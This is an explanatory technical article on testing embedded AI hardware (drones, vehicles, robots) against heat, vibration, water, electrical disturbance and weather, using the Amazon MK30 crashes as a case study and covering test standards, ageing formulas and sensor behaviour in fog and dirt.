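# Physical and environmental testing of embedded AI: sensor degradation, timing, hardware-in-the-loop and fail-safe behaviour

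## Why is testing the AI model alone not enough?

An embedded AI system is a device whose sensing, computing and physical action depend on a learned model, a program trained on examples, that runs on board. Self-driving cars, delivery drones, warehouse robots and some medical instruments are embedded AI systems. Developers usually start with the cheapest test, which is to run the model on recorded images or sensor logs that were not used in training and count its mistakes. Physical and environmental testing covers the rest of the device. Engineers heat, shake and wet the device, dirty its lenses, time its responses and deliberately break its parts to find out how the whole system behaves in the places where people will use it.

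A device can pass tests on stored data and still fail in use for reasons unrelated to the model. Two drone crashes in Oregon are a useful first example because the sequence of events is short and fairly well documented.

### The Pendleton crashes

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed at a closed test range near Pendleton. The MK30 has six propellers, weighs about 78 lb (35 kg) and takes off, flies and lands autonomously. *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (Claims Journal, 2025), which carries a Bloomberg investigation, reports that shortly before 10 a.m. one drone dropped its package at a dummy house, flew back to its landing pad and cut power to its propellers while 217 feet (66 m) up. Four minutes later, a second drone did the same at 183 feet. Nobody was hurt.

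Bloomberg reviewed documents from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates aircraft accidents, and reported that a software update had made the lidar on Amazon's delivery drones more prone to errors in rain. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and the drones used it to estimate their height. No public account explains the physics, but a more sensitive receiver may have also picked up weak reflections from nearby raindrops and registered them as a surface. According to Bloomberg, the lidar gave false altitudes in light rain and the software registered a landing. DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025) quotes the NTSB as saying the drones "erroneously determined they had touched down". Stopping the propellers is correct after a real touchdown, but at 66 m it starts a fall of about 3.7 seconds,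 ignoring air resistance.

The role of rain is disputed. FLYING magazine's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a third-party copy of the NTSB record (WPR25LA063), blames a recent software update that gave the aircraft a wrong altitude, after which its motors lost power. It does not mention rain. It lists the weather as visual meteorological conditions (VMC), but that category concerns visibility and distance from cloud, and light rain can satisfy it. The update, the false altitude and the shutdown are therefore well established, but the trigger for the false readings is less certain.

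The earlier MK27 model had two squat switches, metal prongs under the body that push in when the aircraft touches the ground. According to one of Bloomberg's unnamed sources, its navigation system confirmed a landing if two of three sensors agreed: the lidar and the two switches. The MK30 has no squat switches, and three people told Bloomberg that such a backup might have prevented the crashes. Amazon spokesperson Kate Kudrna denied this, calling the reporting misleading and saying it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She added that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and now uses several sensor inputs, so a wrong lidar reading can no longer cause an accident. She declined to describe how Amazon had done this.

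The critics seem to be right on the narrow question of logic, because under the MK27's rule two open switches would have contradicted a false lidar reading. Amazon's repair also suggests that one bad reading had been enough before. But in a June 2019 crash at Manassas, Virginia, the rule for combining redundant signals mattered more than the presence of a switch. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* describes an experimental uncrewed aircraft, built by Aurora Flight Sciences, that had squat switches. Its software went into ground mode if the switches closed *or* if it detected a spike in acceleration. Airframe vibration produced such a spike in flight, the lift motors went to idle, and the aircraft dropped onto the runway.

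None of these accounts shows that a learned model failed. *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), an AI-generated summary on the AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), attributes the crashes to an "AI malfunction". The other accounts support only the claim that a distance sensor gave a wrong reading and the landing logic acted on it. The MK30 does have an onboard perception system, which among other things looks for a clear place to land in an emergency. Amazon could have tested that system on any number of stored images without finding the cause of the crashes.

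The fault came to light on a test range. Amazon said in a statement carried by GeekWire that it flies aircraft there to push them past their limits, and FLYING describes the December flights as a trial of a software upgrade. Wrecking two drones in an empty field is the kind of loss to expect when a physical test finds a fault.

### Where each test enters the loop

An embedded AI system works in a loop of sensing, computing and acting. A sensor turns light, sound, force or reflected laser pulses into numbers. A computer cleans up the numbers, runs the learned model on them and passes the result to decision logic, which picks an action. Actuators such as motors, brakes or valves carry out the action. This changes what the sensor detects next, and the loop repeats, often many times a second.

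A test on stored data leaves out both ends of this loop, the sensor and the actuators. The data reflect the sensor's condition on the day of the recording. If an engineer had checked the Pendleton update by replaying old flight logs, the software would have received altitudes that the lidar returned at its old sensitivity, without the false readings produced by the new setting. The software's decisions also have no effect on the rest of the log. If it wrongly stops a propeller, the test records one bad value and the recorded flight continues unchanged. The test also ignores processing time, so a desktop computer that takes a minute to process an image can get the same score as one that takes a hundredth of a second.

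Other tests enter the loop elsewhere, and each leaves something out.

| Test | Where it enters | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model on stored data | After the sensor, before the decision logic | The live sensor, delay, the device's own movement |
| Heat, vibration, water and electrical tests | The hardware at every stage | Whether the outputs suit the driving or flying task |
| Sensor in rain, fog, dirt or glare | Between the world and the sensor | What the device does with a poor measurement |
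| Timing on the device's own computer | From an event at the sensor to the physical response | Whether the response is the correct one |
| Comparison of device and laboratory outputs | The model's output, for the same input on both machines | Whether either output is right |
| Hardware-in-the-loop: the real computer or sensor runs against a simulated world | The device's electrical or physical interfaces; its outputs alter the simulation | Whatever the simulation gets wrong |
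| Fault injection: engineers cause a fault on purpose | Any link | Faults that nobody thought of |
| Track or flight test | The whole loop | Rare events and weather that did not occur that day |

If rain caused the false altitude reading at Pendleton, a bench test of a wet lidar would have revealed the error, but only a test that included the landing logic would have shown its consequences.

### Operating conditions

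All of these tests need declared operating conditions to test against. These are the places, weather, speeds and other circumstances for which a maker declares the system fit. The road-vehicle standards call them the operational design domain, or ODD. A document from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives some of them for the MK30: flight up to 400 feet above the ground, a cruising speed of up to 73 mph, a payload of up to 5 lb and a range of 7.5 miles.

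Limits of that sort are easy to write down and check, but dust is harder. Amazon says it knew before it began deliveries around Phoenix that the air there would be dustier than at its other sites, and that it had designed the drone to be safe in such places. Flights then showed that dust could interfere with an altitude sensor and, in extremely rare cases, could have given the drone a wrong reading of its position. The company reports no safety issue from this, but it paused its service for two months and changed the aircraft. FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action* reports that it evaluated the changes over more than 5,000 test flights. "Suburban Phoenix in daylight" is a good enough description for a customer, but a tester also needs to know how much dust is between the sensor and the ground, because the sensor responds to it.

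### Fault, error and failure

Engineers use three terms to separate cause from effect in an accident. A fault is a defect or disturbance, an error is the wrong internal state it causes, and a failure is the wrong behaviour visible from outside. At Pendleton, the fault was in the updated altitude sensing, the error was that the aircraft's stored state was "landed" while it was 66 m up, and the failure was the loss of thrust.

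The terms fault, error and failure apply at each level of a system. The false altitude reading is a failure of the lidar but an external fault for the landing logic. Testers can also use the distinction to look for faults and errors before they lead to a failure. A fault can stay in a device for months without effect until certain conditions activate it, so a clean flight record does not prove that the device has no faults. An error can be caught if another component detects an impossible change, such as the aircraft dropping from 66 m to zero between two readings.

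### Broken parts and inadequate designs

A malfunction is a departure from specification, such as a broken wire, a flipped memory cell or a programmer's mistake. Functional safety deals with malfunctions, but a system can also behave inadequately for the situation when every part meets its specification. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) covers those cases, and the main road-vehicle standards treat the two fields separately.

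Another NTSB report, DCA19CA170, describes an inadequate design. Wind stronger than the designers had allowed for pushed an experimental aircraft sideways, and its contingency logic could not bring it back to the planned abort zone in time. When it reached the outer geofence, a virtual boundary around the test area, it cut power to all its motors and dropped to the ground, "as designed". The manufacturer concluded that it had done too few tests in high crosswinds. In the similar Aurora crash, engineers had set the threshold for ground detection from earlier vibration measurements, but the aircraft vibrated more during the accident flight. The detection logic worked as written in both aircraft, so a search for broken components would have missed the cause.

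The public accounts do not settle whether the MK30 drones malfunctioned or their design was insufficient. If the updated lidar no longer met its requirement for altitude accuracy, the drones malfunctioned. If it did meet that requirement, but no requirement covered the conditions of that morning, the design was insufficient. The repetition points away from a worn or broken part, because two aircraft seldom wear out within four minutes of each other. In October 2025, two MK30s struck the same crane boom in Tolleson, Arizona, the second while the crane's operator was still investigating the first strike. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association took that as a sign of a systemic problem, although the preliminary NTSB findings that FLYING summarises give no cause. Identical software in identical conditions tends to make the same mistake, so a second copy of the same design offers little protection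 against a flaw in it.

Testers check for malfunctions by introducing faults and watching how the device responds. To find insufficiencies, they have to search for circumstances in which a healthy device behaves badly, and there is no list of these to work through. For example, a detector may miss a person in heavy spray while running exactly the computation its developers shipped. Most of the difficulty in testing learned models lies in this search, because nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like.

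### A car that has to stop

The price of a weakness anywhere in the loop is easiest to see in a car braking for an obstacle. Its stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is the speed, t the time between the obstacle's appearance and the onset of braking, and a the deceleration, taken here as constant. The first term is the distance the car covers at full speed before the brakes bite. The second is the braking distance. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 m.

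Every further 0.1 s of delay adds 2 m to the stopping distance. If the obstacle is 43.3 m away, a car delayed by that extra 0.1 s still needs 2 m to stop when it reaches the obstacle, and hits it at √(2 × 6 × 2), about 4.9 m/s or 18 km/h. With the original delay, a slippery road that limits deceleration to 4 m/s² increases the stopping distance to 60 m. A dirty lens shortens the distance at which the car can see the obstacle. If the car first detects it at 40 m, then with the original delay and good brakes it hits the obstacle at about 6.3 m/s, or 23 km/h.

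The model's accuracy also affects how far the car travels before it reacts to an obstacle, but an average score does not show by how much. Suppose the car is moving at 20 m/s and processes ten images a second, and the detector misses the obstacle in one image out of twenty. Each miss at the start delays detection by 0.1 s, during which the car travels 2 m. If the misses are independent, three in a row, which add 6 m, will happen about once in 8,000 times. Misses caused by a smear of mud on the lens are not independent, because the mud is still there in the next image. The detector can score 95% on stored images in either case.

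## Which heat, vibration, water and electrical tests must the hardware pass, and what do they miss?

Methods for testing hardware against heat, vibration, water and electrical disturbance are much older than embedded AI. The US military published the first edition of its MIL-STD-810 test standard in 1962, and laboratories test a self-driving car's computer much as they test a radio. These tests are good at finding parts that break, but weaker at detecting when a working camera starts sending worse pictures.

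### How engineers build a test

Suppose a manufacturer wants to test a unit that holds a camera and a computer and sits behind the windscreen of a delivery van in Arizona. Its engineers start with a life profile, which lists what the unit will go through from the factory to the scrapyard, including transport, storage, hot afternoons in a car park, driving and repairs. They then give each phase a stress level and a duration. For heat, they can use the US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-810H Method 501.7 High Temperature*. In its hottest climate category, which includes the south-western United States, outdoor air peaks at 49 °C and the air around equipment stored in the sun peaks at 71 °C. Closed compartments with windows, such as a vehicle cabin, can reach 71 to 85 °C, so the van's unit needs a test at about 85 °C.

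Before heating the unit, the testers inspect it and run it at room temperature to get a baseline. They change the chamber's temperature by no more than 3 °C a minute, to avoid adding a thermal shock. The rest depends on the phase of life:

- **Storage.** The unit stays off for at least seven 24-hour cycles of heating and cooling. The testers check it only after it has returned to room temperature.
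- **Operation.** The unit goes through at least three cycles and has to work when it is at its hottest, which can be some time after the chamber peaks. The testers check it again after it cools.
- **Standby.** The unit soaks in the heat while off and then has to start working quickly, like the computer in a parked van.

When testers operate the unit in the chamber, they include its highest-power modes because its own waste heat adds to the chamber's heat. If the unit fails a check, the preferred response is to replace it with a new one and restart the test from the first step.

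Method 501.7 leaves the pass criteria to the test plan. Testers run an "operational checkout" and compare the results with the baseline, but the maker decides what the checkout contains. Under a careless plan, the van's unit could pass just by switching on and sending images.

### What each stress does to sensors and computers

Heat changes the behaviour of electronics well before it destroys them. The test laboratory Intertek's *Demonstrating Environmental Readiness for Military and Defense Equipment* lists effects such as drifting values in semiconductors and sealing compounds giving off vapour that settles on optical surfaces. In a camera, heat also increases dark current, the charge that collects in a pixel without any light. It roughly doubles with every 7 °C, so between 25 °C and 81 °C it grows about 256-fold, and the random noise it adds about 16-fold. The lens and its mount expand,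 which can shift the focus. In a lidar, the laser's wavelength drifts as it warms, and the narrow filter that keeps sunlight off the detector may then block part of the returning pulse. Heat can also make an inertial sensor, which measures rotation and acceleration, report a slow turn while it is standing still. An uncorrected error of 0.1 degrees per second becomes a 6-degree heading error after one minute. A hot processor may slow itself down and produce results late.

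Cold weakens batteries and stiffens lubricants, which matters for a lidar with rotating parts. Intertek gives cold-test temperatures from −20 °C for basic ground equipment to −65 °C for high-altitude aircraft systems.

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-810H Method 503.7 Temperature Shock* defines a shock as a change in air temperature of more than 10 °C within a minute. The damage is usually worst near the surface, where cameras and lidars have their windows. Shock can shatter optical parts, open seals and cause frost or water to form quickly enough to disrupt electronics. When testers expect repeated shocks but have no better information, they apply at least three in each direction, although little data supports any particular number. A warehouse robot goes through a temperature shock every time it drives out of a freezer at −20 °C into a loading bay at 20 °C and 50% humidity. Water in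 the bay's air condenses on any surface below about 9 °C, so the robot's lens can fog over even if it suffers no lasting damage.

Vibration cracks solder joints, wears connectors and can turn a camera slightly in its bracket. A camera turned by half a degree makes an object 50 m away appear about 0.44 m to one side of its true position, even if every image is sharp. During vibration, images blur and an inertial sensor may register the shaking as movement. That kind of signal sent Aurora's aircraft into ground mode in flight at Manassas. *Environmental and EMC Qualification for AV Platform Hardware* (2026), a checklist for self-driving vehicles on a personal website, recommends checking calibration before and after vibration. It also recommends recording the loads at the actual site, since pallet impacts and potholes shake a vehicle differently.

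Makers usually state protection against water and dust as an IP code. IP67 means that dust cannot get in and that the unit survives brief immersion. The code covers only what gets inside the housing, so a unit can pass even when water covers the outside of its lens. Humid air can also enter slowly through vents and condense on the inside of the lens or corrode the circuit board. The checklist's most useful advice here is to repeat the water test after vibration and temperature cycling, because seals that hold when the unit is new may leak once its parts have moved. At airports, de-icing fluid may also damage lens coatings and swell seals.

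The supply voltage drops when a starter motor turns or a large heater switches on. If the drop resets the main computer, the vehicle loses perception until the computer restarts. A shorter dip might restart only one sensor, and the computer could then combine that sensor's measurements with others from a different moment. The test has to apply these dips while the unit is running, and the checklist requires the unit to record the dip and the recovery.

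The hardware needs two tests for electromagnetic interference. An emissions test measures the radio noise that the device gives off, which can interfere with its own satellite-navigation receiver. An immunity test exposes the device to strong radio fields and electrical pulses. Both tests need the full software load, because a computer processing camera images produces different electrical noise from an idle one. The immunity test also needs to check for more than resets. The checklist includes clock drift, lost data packets and false detections, all of which can occur while the device appears to run normally.

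### Which standard covers what

No single standard covers all of these stresses for every kind of device.

| Standard | Applies to | Heat, vibration and moisture | Power supply | Radio interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-810H | Military equipment | Yes | Only as a condition within other tests | No; MIL-STD-461 covers it |
| RTCA DO-160G | Aircraft equipment | Yes | Yes | Yes, and lightning |
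| IEC 60068 | Electrical products in general | Yes | No | No; IEC 61000 covers it |
| ISO 16750 | Electronics in road vehicles | Yes, with ISO 20653 for water and dust | Yes | No; ISO 11452 and CISPR 25 cover it |
| AEC-Q100 | Individual chips for cars | Heat, temperature cycles and humidity | Not the vehicle's supply | Mainly static discharge into the chip |

MIL-STD-810H is a guide to designing tests, and ANSI's *Environmental Engineering Considerations and Laboratory Tests* notes that it "does not impose design or test specifications". The phrase "tested to MIL-STD-810H" on a drone's data sheet therefore means little unless the maker also gives the methods, levels and pass criteria. ANSI lists Change 1 to revision H as the most recent version, and the latest entry in the edition history in GlobalSpec's *Environmental Engineering Considerations and Laboratory Tests* is from May 2022. IB-Lenhardt's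 *MIL-STD-461H Published* (2026) reports that the Department of Defense released MIL-STD-461H, the companion standard for electromagnetic interference, on 17 April 2026 to replace the 2015 edition. One change, according to In Compliance Magazine's *MIL-STD-461H*, is that test reports must now include photographs of the actual set-up, with its grounding and dimensions.

DO-160 has more fixed content. RTCA, a US aviation standards body, writes it with its European counterpart EUROCAE, which publishes the same text as ED-14. The current edition, DO-160G, dates from December 2010. It has 26 sections, according to GlobalSpec's *Environmental Conditions and Test Procedures for Airborne Equipment*. The FAA's *RTCA Document DO-160 versions D, E, F, and G* (2011) strongly encourages manufacturers to use this edition for new equipment. EUROCAE (2025) says the tests are meant to determine how equipment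 performs in conditions representative of flight, so in principle they cover performance as well as survival.

RTCA (2026) expects to publish a revision, DO-160H, in autumn 2026. It reports more than 2,000 comments on the draft, which updates all 26 sections. The agenda in RTCA's *Ninety-Eighth Meeting Special Committee 135* (2026), for a meeting that began on 31 August, still listed unresolved comments on four sections, including the one on power input. The committee was also due to consider a motion to publish. DO-160G remains the edition to use until DO-160H is published.

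For road vehicles, the checklist cites the 2023 editions of the ISO 16750 parts on electrical, mechanical and climatic loads. IEC 60068 is a library of separate test methods, and each part has its own edition date. A test report should therefore give the part and year for each method used, such as random vibration or damp heat.

Unlike the others, AEC-Q100 qualifies chips before they are soldered to a board. It comes from the Automotive Electronics Council, an industry group. All About Circuits gives four grades, all starting at −40 °C: Grade 3 extends to 85 °C, Grade 2 to 105 °C, Grade 1 to 125 °C and Grade 0 to 150 °C. ASM International lists 2,000 temperature cycles between −55 °C and 150 °C for Grade 0 and 1,000 for Grade 1. Document Center's *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* describes the separate baseline for ordinary chips as not aimed at extreme uses such as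 under a car's bonnet. An automotive grade is evidence about a design and a production process rather than about each chip. In slides for a NASA workshop, Lilani, Yarbrough and colleagues note that makers run some of the tests only on the first three production lots and during later requalification.

A robot whose chips are all Grade 1 can still fail in the heat, because the grade does not cover the lens, connectors, solder joints or learned model.

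### Testing to pass and testing to break

In a qualification test, engineers fix the stress in advance and the unit passes or fails. Highly accelerated life testing (HALT) has no pass mark. Engineers apply heat, cold, rapid temperature changes and vibration, separately and then together, and make each more severe in steps until the unit stops working and then until it is permanently damaged. They strengthen the weakest part and repeat the process. HALT shows how much margin the design has but not how long it will last, because nobody can convert ten minutes of severe vibration at 120 °C into years of use in a van.

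To estimate a lifetime, engineers apply a milder stress for longer and use a formula to convert test hours into service hours. The usual formula for heat is the Arrhenius acceleration factor:

AF = exp[(Ea/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_stress)]

Ea is the activation energy, the energy barrier of the process that wears the part out. k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. T_use and T_stress are the temperatures in service and in the test, in kelvin. For an activation energy of 0.7 eV, a chip that runs at 55 °C (328 K) in use and a test at 125 °C (398 K), Ea/k is about 8,123 K and 1/T_use − 1/T_stress is about 0.000536 per kelvin. Their product is 4.35, and exp(4.35) is about 78. A 1,000-hour test thus represents about 78,000 hours of use, or nearly nine years of continuous operation.

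The acceleration factor depends heavily on the activation energy, which varies from one wear process to another. At 0.5 eV the factor is 22, and at 0.9 eV it is 269. Assuming 0.9 eV for a process with an activation energy of 0.5 eV therefore overstates the life shown by the test by about 12 times.

The temperature in use matters just as much. Monolithic Power Systems' *Automotive Electronics Reliability Testing Starts and Ends with the Mission Profile* describes a standard test of 231 chips for 1,000 hours at 125 °C, and gives an example of a car part that has to operate for 12,000 hours at an average of 87 °C. These are temperatures of the silicon, which can be much hotter than the surrounding air. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, the acceleration factor is only about 8.6, so the test would have to last about 1,400 hours instead of the usual 1,000 to cover that service life.

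The formula holds only if one process causes most of the wear and the same process operates at both temperatures. The temperature must also be either steady or a correctly weighted average, because a chip wears much faster when hot. A chip that spends half its time at 35 °C and half at 75 °C averages 55 °C, but by this formula it wears about twice as fast as a chip that stays at 55 °C.

Many failure mechanisms do not follow the Arrhenius formula. Repeated expansion and contraction cracks solder, and the damage depends mainly on the size and number of the temperature swings. Engineers often estimate how much a test speeds up this damage as (ΔT_test/ΔT_use)^m, where ΔT is the size of the swing and m depends on the material. If the swing is 50 °C in use and 150 °C in the test, an exponent of 2 gives a factor of 9 and an exponent of 4 gives 81. Corrosion also needs moisture, connectors wear from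 movement, and a voltage surge can destroy a chip on its first day. Some kinds of transistor wear are worse in the cold. Engineers also cannot put a finished camera through the chip test, because 125 °C may soften its adhesives and plastic lenses.

Chamber tests in general are poorly suited to assessing long-term ageing. Method 501.7 is meant for exposures of months rather than years, and the Department of Defense recommends tests in the natural environment for ageing that builds up over longer periods. Trials in real arctic, desert and tropical conditions have found serious problems that laboratory tests missed, which is a good reason to do both.

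### Undamaged hardware that performs worse

A unit can pass every test in the table and still have a camera that has turned by half a degree or produces noisier images than those the model was trained on. A check for damage misses these changes because nothing is broken. *Machines that know they are aging* (Chin, Zhang and Venkateshkumar, 2026) describes a slower form of the same problem, in which batteries, sensors and processors gradually decline until they no longer perform at the level the software was designed for, without any single fault that would trigger a diagnostic. In the paper's simulations of a marine vehicle, performance was good early in a long mission and then fell steadily as battery capacity and sensor accuracy declined.

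The *Environmental and EMC Qualification for AV Platform Hardware* checklist calls for limits on image quality, time stamps, lost packets, the delay of brake and steering commands, and calibration drift, rather than accepting "no visible damage" as a pass. The checklist is published on a personal website and has no authority as a standard, but its criteria are sensible. Most of them concern the data entering the model, and a tester can also set limits on the model's output.

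To test the van's unit this way, the testers could point the camera through a window in the chamber at scenes that stay the same while the temperature changes: a child-sized dummy, a bicycle and an empty stretch of floor. They would take the baseline through the same window, since the glass may distort the picture. The unit would run its full software throughout the heating and cooling, and at intervals the testers would also feed stored images directly into its computer. If the results get worse on the live scenes but not on the stored images, the camera has changed. If both get worse, the computer needs a closer look.

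The limits for this test might be:

- The detector misses the dummy at most one percentage point more often than at room temperature.
- The direction it reports for each target shifts by no more than 0.1 degrees.
- Its average confidence score for the dummy falls by no more than 0.05.
- It reports no objects on the empty floor.

These figures are illustrative, and the real ones should come from the vehicle's task. If heat reduces the detection range below the van's stopping distance, the unit should fail the test, even if its electronics still work.

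The limit on confidence scores gives a warning before the detector starts to miss objects. Detectors usually give each object a score between 0 and 1, and the software ignores objects below a threshold, for example 0.5. If heat lowers the dummy's score from 0.9 to 0.6, the detector still finds it every time, so the miss rate does not change. But the margin above the threshold has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.1, and a little rain or darkness may remove the rest.

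To check a limit of one percentage point, testers need about 8,000 independent images at each temperature. That gives them an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 95% to 94% at the usual 5% significance level. Method 501.7 allows 15 minutes for the check before they have to re-establish the chamber's conditions, which is time for 9,000 images at ten a second. But images of a motionless dummy are far from independent, so the testers need many different scenes, perhaps shown on a screen in front of the camera. If they repeat exactly the same scenes at each temperature, they can compare the results image by image and need fewer images.

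After the unit cools, the testers run all the scenes again to see which errors remain. Those errors suggest a lasting change, such as a shifted lens. The others were effects of temperature, which the maker may be able to correct in software or avoid by narrowing the declared operating conditions. Running the same scenes before and after a vibration test shows whether the camera has moved, and running them during the vibration shows how much the blur reduces accuracy.

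Neither Method 501.7 nor the checklist gives a figure for how much accuracy a detector loses at 85 °C or after vibration, and Chin and colleagues simulated their vehicle rather than measuring a real one. The dark-current arithmetic doesn't predict the loss either, because sixteen times more dark noise may make no difference in bright sunlight, where light from the scene swamps it, but may hide a pedestrian at night. A maker has to measure the loss on its own combination of lens, sensor and model, including in dark scenes.

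## How do weather, dirt and wear change what the sensors report?

Heat and vibration reach a sensor through its housing, whereas fog, rain, snow, glare and dirt interfere with light or radio waves before the detector receives them. A fully working camera can therefore produce an image in which a pedestrian is almost invisible. The harm each does depends on how the sensor works. A camera relies on light from the scene, while lidar and radar send out their own laser pulses and radio waves.

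*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults of these three sensors into five groups by root cause. Hardware faults include cracked lenses and weakening lasers. Environmental faults cover weather, dirt and interference. In a calibration fault, the sensor works but points slightly off or measures with a bias. In a software fault, the sensor's firmware drops, delays or garbles the data. Synergistic faults are combinations, such as a cracked lens letting in moisture, which condenses.

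Possenti and colleagues use "fault" more loosely than the safety standards do. Under those standards, fog belongs to SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), while cracks, drift and firmware errors are mostly malfunctions.

### Cameras

Fog scatters some of an object's light away from the camera and scatters daylight into the lens, so distant objects fade towards an even grey. Falling rain leaves faint streaks, but drops on the lens cover do more harm because each one bends light and distorts a patch of the picture. Snowflakes hide parts of objects, and snow on the ground hides lane markings and kerbs. Low sun can push pixels to their maximum value, which erases detail, and light bouncing between the lens elements adds bright patches elsewhere in the frame.

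A speck of mud on the cover is too close to the lens to be in focus, so it appears as a soft dark patch that can look like a shadow. As a camera ages, it develops dead pixels, scratches and haze, and a lens that has moved in its mount blurs or warps the picture.

### Lidar

Fog weakens a lidar's laser pulse on the way out and back, and the droplets reflect some of the pulse straight to the detector. If this reflection is stronger than the echo from an object farther away, the lidar may report a point in the fog and miss the object. Rain weakens the pulse less, but it wets the road, and wet asphalt returns so little laser light that gaps can appear in the data where the ground should be. Snowflakes show up as false points, mostly close to the sensor. Sunlight and pulses from other lidars add noise.

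As with fog, a lidar's light passes through dirt on the window twice, on the way out and on the way back. If a film of mud lets through 80% of the light, the echo keeps 64% of its strength. For a target that fills the beam, the echo in clear air weakens with the square of distance, so the film cuts the lidar's maximum range by a fifth. An ageing laser also reduces range, and wear in a rotating scanner reduces its field of view or scan rate. A lidar that has tilted by one degree can make a flat road look like an obstacle.

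### Radar

Car radars typically work at around 77 GHz, a wavelength of about 4 mm. Fog droplets measure between 1 and 40 thousandths of a millimetre, so the waves pass them almost unchanged. Raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength and weaken the signal. Heavy rain causes a loss of roughly 10 decibels per kilometre, which means the power falls to a tenth over that distance. A radar signal travels 200 m to reach a car 100 m away and return, so it keeps about 63% of the power it would have in dry air.

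Water, ice or mud on the radome, the plastic cover over the antenna, can weaken the signal more than rain in the air does. Darkness and glare do not affect radar, but guard rails and tunnel walls can reflect the signal and produce ghost targets. A radar misaligned by one degree reports a car 100 m ahead as about 1.75 m, or half a lane, to one side. Ageing can weaken the receiver's amplifier or disable parts of the antenna. By the formula Possenti and colleagues use, an antenna with a quarter of its elements not working loses 2.5 decibels and keeps 56% of its signal power. Radar echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, so if that loss applies once, the maximum range falls by about 13%.

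### How much signal fog leaves

The usual measure of fog is visibility, the distance at which an object's contrast drops to 5% of its clear-air value. The standard model for a camera is Koschmieder's law:

I = Jt + A(1 − t), where t = exp(−βd)

I is the brightness the camera records, J the object's brightness in clear air, A the brightness of the fog, d the distance and β the extinction coefficient, the rate at which the fog removes light. Contrast is proportional to t. Setting t to 0.05 at the visibility distance V gives β = ln(20)/V, or about 3/V. A visibility of 50 m therefore means a coefficient of about 0.06 per metre.

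The car in the first section needed 43.3 m to stop from 20 m/s. At that distance, βd is 2.6 and the camera image keeps exp(−2.6), or about 7%, of the object's contrast. On a scale of 0 to 255, a dark coat that was 200 levels darker than its background appears about 15 levels darker. The lidar pulse travels the distance twice, so if the same coefficient applies to its infrared light, the echo keeps exp(−5.2), or about 0.6%, of its clear-air strength at that distance.

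Whether either sensor still works depends on noise as well as on these percentages. Software may recover an edge from 15 levels if the image has little noise, while the lidar needs its weakened echo to stand out from both the noise and the fog's own reflection. In *FogDrive*, Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) simulated a 64-channel lidar in fog of this density and got almost no returns from beyond about 36 m. With the reaction time and brakes assumed earlier, a car can stop within 36 m only from 18 m/s (65 km/h) or less. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), a car relying on that lidar would hit the obstacle at about 34 km/h.

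Definitions of visibility also differ. The lidar model in Possenti and colleagues' toolkit uses a contrast threshold of 2%, which makes the coefficient 3.9/V. At 50 m visibility, the coefficient is then 0.078 per metre, and the same lidar echo keeps 0.1% of its strength instead of 0.6%. Two laboratories can therefore report the same visibility but test in fogs whose coefficients differ by 30%.

### Three ways to test in bad weather

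The cheapest method is to corrupt recorded data. Testers take a clear recording, add fog, drops or dirt by formula and run the detector on both versions. The labels on the clear recording give the position of every object in both, and testers can repeat one scene at any severity. The formula is the weak point, partly because rendering fog requires the distance to whatever each pixel shows. A simulator can supply that distance, but with a real camera it has to be estimated. Koschmieder's law also assumes that the fog is evenly lit, which is reasonable by day but not at night, when headlights and street lamps light the fog from within. And because the corruption is added after the sensor, the camera's exposure doesn't adjust to the weather as it would on the road.

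Possenti and colleagues' toolkit works this way for a much wider range of faults. It has 94 routines, of which 41 alter camera images, 27 alter lidar points and 26 alter radar scans. Faults that vary in degree come in four severities, from mild to extreme. The toolkit can keep a crack in the same place from frame to frame, redraw transient effects every time, or weaken a laser gradually. It labels each altered frame with its fault and stores the random seeds, so another laboratory can reproduce the run.

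The routines reproduce the symptoms of faults rather than the underlying physics, and their severity levels are not calibrated against damaged sensors. "Severe" mud on a lens does not correspond to a particular thickness of mud, and severe fog for the camera may not match severe fog for the lidar. Each frame can have only one fault, apart from nine built-in combinations. The published examples show one frame per sensor and do not measure how much accuracy a detector loses. The toolkit is useful for finding which faults a detector is sensitive to, but not yet for estimating how often it will fail.

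Fog and rain chambers expose the real sensor to real water droplets. Nozzles fill a tunnel with droplets, and an instrument measures how much light crosses a known distance, so testers can set and check the density. The main limit is the tunnel's length. For example, a dummy 43.3 m away does not fit into a 30 m tunnel. Testers can place it at 25 m and thicken the fog to an extinction coefficient of 0.104 per metre to get the same total loss of contrast, but the dummy then looks 1.7 times as large in the image and is easier to recognise. The thicker fog also sends more laser light back from close to the lidar. In rain chambers, large drops must fall roughly ten metres to approach full speed, so they fall too slowly under a low ceiling. Bare walls can also fill the radar scan with reflections.

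Driving in real weather distorts sensor data the least but gives testers the least control over conditions. Light and traffic change along with the fog, and there is usually no clear-weather recording of the same scene for comparison. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2020), by Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, collected about 10,000 km of driving with cameras, lidar and radar in natural fog and snow, which became an early standard dataset. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) uses synthetic fog at visibilities of 30, 50 and 75 m, partly because real datasets typically lack visibility labels. A visibility meter on the test car would provide these labels for new recordings, but it would not supply data from the rarest and worst weather, when test crews may reasonably decide not to drive.

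### Accuracy against severity

A severity curve shows how a detector's accuracy changes as conditions get worse. Testers run the same scenes at several severities, plot accuracy against severity and mark the lowest accuracy acceptable for the vehicle. They then test more severities near the point where the curve crosses that minimum to locate the limit more precisely.

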